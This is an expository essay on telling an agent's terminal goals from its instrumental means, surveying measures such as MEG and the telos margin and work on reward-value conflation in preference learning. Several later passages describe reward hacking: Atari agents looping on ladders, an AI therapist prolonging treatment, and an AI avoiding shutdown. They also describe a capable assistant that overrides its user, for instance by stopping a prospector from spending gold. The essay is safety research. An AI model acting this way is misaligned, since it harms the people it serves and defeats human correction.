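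The choice of environments also matters because a reward learned under one set of rules may have the wrong optimal policies under another, even if the two sets are nearly the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this for a wide class of models of behavior. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* illustrates the difference between layouts with two grids, and the same difference appears across 200 randomly sampled grids. A teacher with a limited budget therefore has to find environments that together remove the remaining ambiguity, then choose the most informative examples within them.

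Real agents are also only approximately optimal. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward under which two observed experts look nearly optimal can still lead to a policy that performs poorly under the experts' own reward. So a goal that fits an agent's behavior well in two environments may fail in a third.

A published proposal called *focus* also uses many environments, but it doesn't reduce the result to one score. A goal in this proposal is a rule that picks out, for each environment, the states the agent should reach. The observer considers only goals with shorter descriptions than the policy, which excludes contrived ones, and records four numbers for each:

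- *complexity*, which rises with the length of the goal's description;
- *generalization*, the share of environments and starting points from which the policy reaches the goal, with a deduction if a random policy would soon reach it too;
- *efficiency*, the number of steps an optimal policy would need, divided by the number this policy takes;
- *explainability*, how closely the policy's actions match those that a policy trained to pursue the goal would favor.

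The focus of a policy is the whole table of these numbers for every goal, so it doesn't single out one goal. A tentative suggestion is to single out a goal if its generalization is about twice that of the runner-up. For the weaver, the band would generalize to all 100 valleys and the wool to 99, so neither would stand out. The band would have a two-to-one lead over plain wool only if the stranger made the offer in at least half the valleys, and it would still tie with "take wool, unless someone offers a band". The length limit also nearly excludes the band in the original errand, where the goal and the policy each take about 75 bits to describe.

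A critic objected that the formulas were arbitrary. Explainability, for example, measures how far the chosen action's value falls short of the best action's value, as a percentage of the best action's value. If the best action is worth 10 and the agent chooses one worth 9, the shortfall is 10 percent. Adding 90 to every value leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but reduces the shortfall to 1 percent. The author came to agree that presenting one formula as the right one is misleading if several fit the intuition equally well.

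### Comparing classes of goals

When the observer has seen only the gathering, one particular pattern loses to the wool by 65 bits. But an observer who suspects that the wool is for a band needn't guess which band. There are 2<sup>60</sup> patterns, each with a score of −35, and if we turn scores into probabilities, as PreDCA does, their combined weight is

2<sup>60</sup> × 2<sup>−35</sup> = 2<sup>25</sup>.

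"Some pattern or other" therefore scores 25 and loses to the wool by only 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1 in the wool's favor. The total stays the same after the weaving starts, because each row halves the number of patterns that still fit and doubles the weight of each one left.

| Rows seen | Patterns that still fit | Score of each | Combined score | Score of the wool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2<sup>60</sup> | −35 | 25 | 30 |
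| 30 | 2<sup>30</sup> | −5 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The observer learns from the weaving which pattern the weaver wants, but the weaving doesn't change the odds that the wool is for a band at all. Those odds depend only on the 15 bits of instructions in the band goal and the 10 bits in the wool goal.

The observer can add other uses for the wool. Suppose it could go into many kinds of product, such as blankets, sails and rugs, and each kind takes all the wool and has its own 15-bit instructions and 60 bits of detail. Each kind adds 2<sup>25</sup> to the score of "the wool is for something", which ties with the wool at 32 kinds and passes it at 33. The wool's many uses made the agent's end hard to identify, but here they help the observer recognize that the wool is a means.

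We constructed this comparison ourselves, and its weakness is that the observer has to decide what to count. The wool goal has variants too, such as "wool ever gathered" and "wool held at the end". If two of them each have a weight of 2<sup>30</sup>, the observer needs 65 kinds of product instead of 33. The number of kinds also depends on the language used to describe the products, much as the number of states in Dreamland depended on who described it. Even if the ends win as a class, the observer may have no idea which one is correct.

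It is still safer to act on the whole probability distribution than on the highest-scoring goal alone. Suppose an assistant could sell the weaver's loom for one extra skein. We scale both goals so that complete success is worth 1, which makes a skein worth 1/40 to someone who wants only wool. If the odds are 32 to 1 that the weaver wants only wool rather than a band, the sale has an expected gain of about 0.024 and an expected loss of about 0.030, because no band could be made without the loom. The assistant should therefore keep the loom, though it would sell it if it considered only the highest-scoring goal.

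The assistant can make this choice without knowing the pattern, because a weaver needs a loom for any of the 2<sup>60</sup> patterns. But an extra 10 bits in favor of the wool, or a different way of scaling the two goals, could reverse the decision.

### Rewarding explanatory reach

The band goal explains why the weaver wants wool. Anyone who knows the band goal and that bands require wool can work out that the weaver will gather it, but knowing only that the weaver wants wool isn't enough to work out the pattern. This seems like a good reason to prefer the band goal, and S(U) doesn't fully reflect it. An observer can record the weaver's choices either by stating the band goal, which takes 75 bits, or by stating the wool goal and then listing the 60 rows, which takes 70.

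So we might add a bonus to a goal's score for each instrumental goal it implies, with each bonus equal to the length of the implied goal's description. The band goal implies the wool goal, whose description is 10 bits long, so the band goal gains 10 bits and wins by 35 to 30.

But an observer can always invent a further end. Suppose the weaver wants to give the band to a king who has asked for this pattern. If this goal takes 90 bits to describe, it starts with a score of only 10. But because it implies both the band and the wool, it gains 85 bits and wins easily with 95, even though the record contains no mention of a king. The observer could then ask what the weaver wants from the king, and each new answer would score higher than the last.

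Limiting the bonus to behavior that the observer has seen would stop this, but S(U) already counts success in that behavior. The rule also fails when the observer has seen only the gathering, because the bonus raises each pattern's score from −35 to −25, which is still far below 30. Every other use of the wool also gets the same bonus.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes the *physical stance*, in which we predict what a system will do from its makeup and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. It defines a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs and an *agent* as a system that optimizes some utility function. The observer gives the two classes equal prior probability, adds up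 the likelihood of the behavior under every member of each class, and applies Bayes' rule. This published method compares classes of explanation, but its classes are agents and devices rather than terminal and instrumental goals.

For each utility function, they assume the agent chooses one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, divided equally among them, and makes a mistake with probability ε. They average over all values of ε because the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is.

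They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with four balloons. Each possible goal was to reach a particular balloon, and a device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| Behavior | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
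| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The same likelihood can be applied to the weaver. If the goal is the band, only one action is best at each of the 100 choices. If the goal is the wool, both colors are equally good in every row, so the observer multiplies the likelihood by 1/2 sixty times. The band therefore gains 60 bits on the wool during the weaving, since the penalty for not knowing ε is the same for both goals. Whether this makes the band score higher overall depends on the prior.

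| Prior weight of a goal | Band's lead after the gathering | Band's lead after the weaving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all goals | 0 bits | 60 bits |
| 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> | −65 bits | −5 bits |
| 2<sup>−2K(U)</sup> | −130 bits | −70 bits |

With the ordinary simplicity prior, the terminal goal still loses by 5 bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest the heavier penalty in the last row for cases where the observer counts computing time against devices. This method doesn't count planning time against agents, so almost everything might otherwise look like an agent. The heavier penalty helps with that problem but makes it even harder for a long terminal goal to beat a short means.

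Equal weights, which Orseau and colleagues used for their four balloons, favor the band, but they can be just as misleading. If the list contains the wool goal and all 2<sup>60</sup> patterns, an observer who has seen only the gathering will be almost certain that the weaver doesn't want wool for its own sake.

The experiments also show reasonable uncertainty about ends. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. For part of the route, the observer can rule out one balloon but can't tell which of the others the triangle is heading for until it passes the entrance to a corridor. But the list of goals contained only balloons. If it had also contained "reach the corridor", that goal would have fit this part of the route too, and a preference for short descriptions might have ranked it above the balloons.

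### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* asks how well a goal predicts what an agent does, without assuming that the agent is perfect. For each level of success the agent could have, we find the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. We then choose the level whose policy best predicts the agent's behavior. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the agent with respect to U is the improvement of this prediction over a uniform random guess:

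MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max over success levels of E<sub>π</sub>[log π<sub>U</sub>(actions) − log π<sub>uniform</sub>(actions)].

Here π<sub>U</sub> is the most random policy at the chosen level. In a Markov decision process, it is a Boltzmann-type policy, in which better actions are more likely. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. It scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80 percent of the time.

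For perfect success under a uniform prior, MEG and g(U) both give 40 bits for the wool and 100 for the band. They can differ when the agent does less well. If the weaver takes 36 of the 40 skeins, MEG gives the wool about 21 bits, compared with 23 for g. A weaver who refused every skein would get 0 bits from g but the full 40 from MEG, because MEG counts avoiding something as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions that a minus sign could separate the two cases.

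Because MEG has no penalty for length, the band easily outscores the wool, but the contrived function also scores 100 bits. To exclude it, the observer chooses which variables the goal may depend on and leaves out the agent's own actions. This works only if the observer thinks to measure the right variables. A neighbor who weighs the gold each week and never looks beyond the valley will find strong evidence for gold and none for the farm. The alternative, mentioned in a footnote, is to penalize complex utility functions, but subtracting K(U) from MEG brings back the weaver's original scores of 30 and 25.

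Even without a penalty, a means can score at least as high as its end. Suppose some variables *screen off* the agent's decisions from the outcome, so that once we know their values, knowing the decisions doesn't help us predict the outcome. The theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals" in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* states that the agent is then at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome, if we consider every utility function over the variables and every utility function over the outcome.

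The amount of wool doesn't screen off the band, because the weaver's later choices of color matter too. But suppose the weaver sends the wool and a written order to a workshop. Together they determine the band, so they score at least as high as the band's 100 bits. If the weaver also always chooses red ink over black for the order, the wool and order score 101 bits, while the band still scores 100 because the ink doesn't affect it. An observer using MEG would then conclude that the weaver cares more about the wool and the written order than about the band.

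MEG also tends to favor goals that are too narrow. One experiment used a windy grid with a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the goal became easier to reach, and MEG with respect to the true reward fell. But MEG stayed high when it was measured using a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained the policy better than the true reward did.

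The same thing happens with a weaver who makes a perfect band but would have accepted any with at least 55 correct rows. The weaver's true goal scores about 77.5 bits, while "exactly this pattern" scores 100. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises this granularity problem with the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin. S(U) errs toward goals that are too simple and MEG toward ones that are too specific.

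A high MEG therefore doesn't identify the agent's goal. It shows that the agent's behavior is close to maximizing some function, but not that any particular function is the agent's own (Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*). MEG also covers only the situations the agent encounters. Its creators suggest that changing those situations might separate true goals from ones that correlate with them.

### The telos margin

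The *telos margin* of a policy is the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest goal it optimizes. This definition alone would make "nothing matters" an excellent explanation, because that goal is extremely short and every policy is optimal for it. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* therefore adds a *specification complexity*, the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's policy from those that are optimal for the goal.

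With this addition, the measure turns out to be nearly the same as S(U). Under a simplicity prior, the policy has a probability of about 2<sup>−K(π)</sup>, and all the policies optimal for U have a combined probability of 2<sup>−g(U)</sup>. Picking out the agent's policy from that group takes K(π) − g(U) bits, so the margin is

K(π) − K(U) − [K(π) − g(U)] = g(U) − K(U).

For the original errand, the behavior takes 75 bits to specify. The band goal also takes 75 bits and leaves almost nothing else to specify, so its margin is about 0. The wool goal takes 10 bits and leaves about 65 bits for the 60 rows and a few instructions, so its margin is also about 0. When the wool is hard to get, the margins match the earlier scores, so the wool goal again wins if the weaving adds fewer than 5 bits of difficulty.

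The margin differs from S(U) mainly in requiring the policy to be exactly optimal for the goal. A single wrong row would therefore disqualify the band as a goal, but not the wool. The essay uses the margin to assess how purposeful an agent is, and a tie between two goals may not matter much for that purpose.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent measures leave the choice between goals to the observer. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a known task and tests whether a model makes full use of its abilities. It first estimates the relevant abilities, such as how accurately the model can measure the blocks it needs for a tower. A score of 1 means the model did as well as those abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. This separates a lack of skill from a lack of effort, which neither S(U) nor MEG does. But the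 weaver would score 1 on both gathering wool and making the band, so the measure can't show which is the terminal goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that we can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways, and that we don't have to interpret it as an agent at all. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats a precise definition of "goal" as an open problem. It says that in the meantime researchers can measure an AI system's *time horizon* without saying what its goals are. The time horizon is the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which the system still succeeds about half the time.

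*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) instead builds two convergent goals into its account of agency. It treats self-preservation as the fundamental goal of any living system, and its formula includes channel capacity, the quantity behind empowerment. Scored on channel capacity alone, the weaver would again do best by never starting the band.

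## What goes wrong when a means is taken for an end

None of these repairs reliably ranks the terminal goal above instrumental goals as an explanation of the agent's behavior, so an observer will sometimes mistake an agent's means for its end. How much this mistake matters depends on how the observer uses that conclusion.

### When the error does no harm

Suppose the neighbor decides that the prospector wants gold for its own sake, and uses this to predict each day's work. The predictions go wrong only when the farm goes up for auction. One mistake in about 3,650 days matters little to a curious neighbor, but it could ruin a banker who had lent out the prospector's gold on the assumption that nobody would withdraw it.

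| What the observer does with "the prospector wants gold" | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicts the work in the valley | Correct |
| Copies the prospector's methods there | As good as the original |
| Predicts what happens at the auction | Wrong |
| Advises the prospector on spending the gold | Bad advice |
| Pursues the goal for the prospector, with greater skill | The prospector may never get the farm |

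Skalse and colleagues give a general condition for when the choice between rewards is harmless. Let data(R) be the behavior that a reward function R would produce, and answer(R) be whatever the observer wants to work out from R, such as the best policy in some environment. The data is sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

data(R₁) = data(R₂) implies answer(R₁) = answer(R₂).

The observer may then infer the wrong reward and still arrive at the right policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is enough for imitating an agent but not for understanding its motives. Even in a familiar environment, two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently, so an assistant that relies on the wrong reward and can't carry out the best policy may choose a poor substitute.

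Whether a reward for a means is harmful can also depend on how patient the agent is. In the earlier shaping example, the bonus of 9 points for finding a nugget has no effect at a discount rate of 0.9, because the later losses of 1 point per step cancel it. If a more patient assistant uses the same reward with a discount rate of 0.99, the later losses total 99 points, so the assistant will avoid nuggets.

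### How a small error can produce the worst policy

Marklund and colleagues use their three-state model to show that valuing a means even slightly too much can be disastrous, although it may seem harmless or even helpful as a way to reward progress. From the common state, "move" takes the agent to the intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the intermediate state, "move" takes it to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. "Stay" lets the agent remain in the common or the intermediate state indefinitely. The rewards in the common, intermediate and goal states are 0, −1 and M respectively, and the aim is the highest average reward per step.

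Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

To compare the states' values over unlimited time, Marklund and colleagues subtract the best average reward from each step's reward before adding them up. Only the differences between states matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0, which gives the intermediate state a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three but is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is only one step away.

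A learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value function and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. We can calculate what an agent that maximizes r̂ would do in our case.

| β | r̂ per step for staying in the intermediate state | r̂ per step for always moving | True reward per step of the policy that r̂ favors |
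|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | −1 |

The change comes at a β of about 0.061, so a reward that is 94 percent correct can lead to the worst policy available. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of 0.003 is enough. The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalizes this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for r̂ earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof assumes that M is greater than 9/β² and ε is less than β/3. For a β of 0.1, that means an M above 900, but in our example an M of 20 is enough.

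An agent can collect the intermediate state's reward on nearly every step, but it can spend at most one step in 102 at the goal. Staying in the intermediate state therefore becomes the better policy once r̂ assigns that state more than 1/101 of the goal's reward.

### Learning the value function by mistake

An observer could easily arrive at such a reward by asking people what they prefer. In a common method, a person sees two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the choice depends on the total reward within each clip, with more random choices when the totals are close. But people also consider what a clip will lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose that people compare the *bootstrapped return*,

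rewards during the clip + V(final state),

where V is the person's own estimate of the future reward from the final state.

Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose in this way and the learner uses the common method, the learned reward can be the value function plus a constant. This happens with unlimited data if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others. Because both steps start in the same state, that state's reward cancels. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two final states, which the learner wrongly treats as a difference in reward.

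In our example, the person's choices would show that the intermediate state is 18.6 points better than the common state, and the learner would assign it 18.6 points more reward per step (the last row of the table). A third theorem states that the resulting policy is the worst possible whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here. The goal is worth reaching only if M is greater than 1, so the method fails in almost every case where there is something to gain. This happens even though the theorem assumes that the person's estimates of value are correct. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value instead.

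A closely related mistake is much less harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The common method then learns the *optimal advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available. Using this as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, like the shaping rewards discussed earlier. In our example, the agent gains 18.6 points for each step it stays in the intermediate state when the reward is the value function, but loses about 1.2 when the reward is the advantage. Knox and colleagues warn that errors in the learned advantage can still change the agent's behavior. The damage depends on the most reward the agent can collect by going around a loop.

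### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. The environment has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but that give a reward well below average.

The earlier model of the valley lacks the first property, because a prospector who reaches the farm stays there and gets a reward of 1 every year. If the prospector doesn't care about gold for its own sake, the values of the camp, the claim and the farm are 8.1, 9 and 10. If the degree of conflation is β, a year at the claim is worth 9β and a year on the farm is worth 1 + 9β. The farm is better at every β, so even complete conflation leaves the policy unchanged. The danger is greater for ends that an agent achieves once and can't go on enjoying, like finishing a band.

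This example also shows how conflation differs from the error that S(U) can make. A conflated reward is still high at the farm, because the farm has a high value, but "ounces of gold" gives no reward there. An agent that maximizes gold would stay at the claim forever, even in an environment where conflation is harmless.

Some of the richer examples come from video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Reaching the key ends the level, but the agent can return to the top rung repeatedly, and Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that stays there indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moves left and right below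 a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only when they froze the human feedback. In their normal procedure, the annotator keeps comparing new clips while the agent trains and so has a chance to correct the reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and builds up to longer periods. If the therapist learned its reward from choices between transcripts, it might value the short exercises for their own sake. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

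In the last example, people want an AI system to shut down. If the system's reward gives some credit for steps toward shutdown, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them. It would then be avoiding shutdown because of the goal of shutting down, whereas the usual argument is that an agent avoids shutdown because it has something else to do.

The theorems about the worst policy cover only the three-state model, so these examples are only illustrations. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. In Private Eye, for instance, the agent sometimes jumps and misses the suspect, which they attribute to a separate error, rewarding near misses.

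### Separating goals from beliefs

If people's choices depend on both reward and value, the learner can try to estimate both. Someone may usually prefer chess clips in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that considers only the rewards within the clips may infer that capturing queens is the goal. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit a reward function and a value function together, so that the value function can account for this preference as a belief about who will win.

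Comparing clips that end in the same state makes it easier to tell ends from means, because the final state has the same value in both. Suppose two week-long clips end with the prospector at camp with ten ounces of gold, but one shows a week at the claim and the other a week on the farm. Both leave the prospector equally well placed, so a preference between them shows which week the prospector likes better for its own sake.

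Their Alignment Theorem gives three conditions under which the method works. The person's preferences over whole futures must follow from some reward function. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first. They must also believe that each clip has only a temporary effect on what happens later. Under these conditions, some pair of reward and value functions fits all the person's choices, and in any pair that fits, the reward function expresses the person's true preferences, even if the beliefs behind the value function are completely wrong.

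They tested this in a simulation with two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so places a high value on the other corners. The two make different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different states, the method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger differences in value slowed learning, and giving all the clips the same final state sped it up.

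The method depends on people seeing outcomes as well as actions, and being able to tell to some extent whether an outcome is what they want. An observer who has only a policy lacks this information. The method also assumes that effects are temporary, which excludes someone who believes that a farm, once sold, is gone for good. Marklund and Van Roy can handle some exceptions by adding fictitious states. If people judge clips by their advantage while holding false beliefs about the world, this method too confuses goals with beliefs.

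### An assistant with greater ability

The error matters most when someone more capable acts on it. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA protocol relies on what she now calls *superimitation*, in which an assistant receives a person's policy, infers the utility function behind it, and pursues that function much better than the person can. Most work on inferring rewards aims only to match the person's performance. An assistant that copied the prospector would pan for gold and then buy the farm, even if it had no idea why. But an assistant that tries to improve on the prospector does whatever best serves the inferred goal, so a mistake about the goal shows up in its behavior.

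If S(U) returned "ounces of gold held", the assistant would open more claims and buy better machinery, which the prospector might welcome at first. It would then try to stop the prospector from spending the gold. If the score returned "ounces of gold ever gathered", the assistant would spend the gold on more mining rather than on the farm, because buying the farm produces no gold. If the score returned "days survived", the assistant might close the shaft, forbid the journey over the mountains, and take the sentry off the gate before the final assault.

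Several parts of Kosoy's proposal might prevent this. She treats people as programs, so the assistant would in principle have access to the person's whole policy, including what the prospector would do if the farm came up for sale tomorrow. That should count heavily against "gold held" as the goal, but it may not count against "gold ever gathered". In the weaver's case, wool explained the behavior better than the band did even after the observer had seen the whole errand. Kosoy has speculated about counting some of the person's thoughts as part of the policy, which might also favor the farm.

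The assistant would also infer the goal only from the person's policy before it began to influence them, so it would have no reason to turn the prospector into someone who really does love gold. But this safeguard can't correct a goal that was wrong from the start. Kosoy is relatively pessimistic about building AI systems that accept correction. Her protocol doesn't depend on it, whereas in the Atari training people kept giving feedback. Tests such as offering the prospector the farm in exchange for all the gold would therefore be most useful before the assistant starts work.

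In a fuller version of the protocol, the assistant bargains on behalf of everyone who might be its user, each with their own beliefs and utility function. This hedges against uncertainty about who the user is, but not between gold and the farm if the same scoring rule picks gold for every possible prospector.

Kosoy has pointed out a more basic difficulty. She expects the inferred utility function to be nearly exact only for an ideal agent, but an ideal agent doesn't need help. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of having an assistant pursue it better. Her solution is to give the assistant an advantage, such as more available actions or faster computers. A prospector who uses a pan perfectly can still benefit from a helper with a dredge. But this still requires the prospector to act almost ideally given their own tools and brain, and few people do.

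The assistant could also avoid relying on a single goal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an application can lose when several rewards fit the data equally well, then choose the option with the best worst-case result across those rewards. Suppose the prospector has twice as much gold as the farm costs. Hoarding fully achieves the gold goal but none of the farm goal, so its worst case is 0. Buying the farm fully achieves the farm goal and leaves half the gold, so its worst case is 1/2. By this rule, the assistant should buy the farm.

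Applying this to S(U) would also require choosing how much worse than the best-fitting goal another goal can fit and still be considered. Gold fit better than the farm by 40 bits, so the cutoff would have to be at least 40 bits for the assistant to consider the farm. If it considered every reward compatible with the policy, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, caution would offer little protection. The assistant also can't protect the farm unless someone has included it among the candidate goals.
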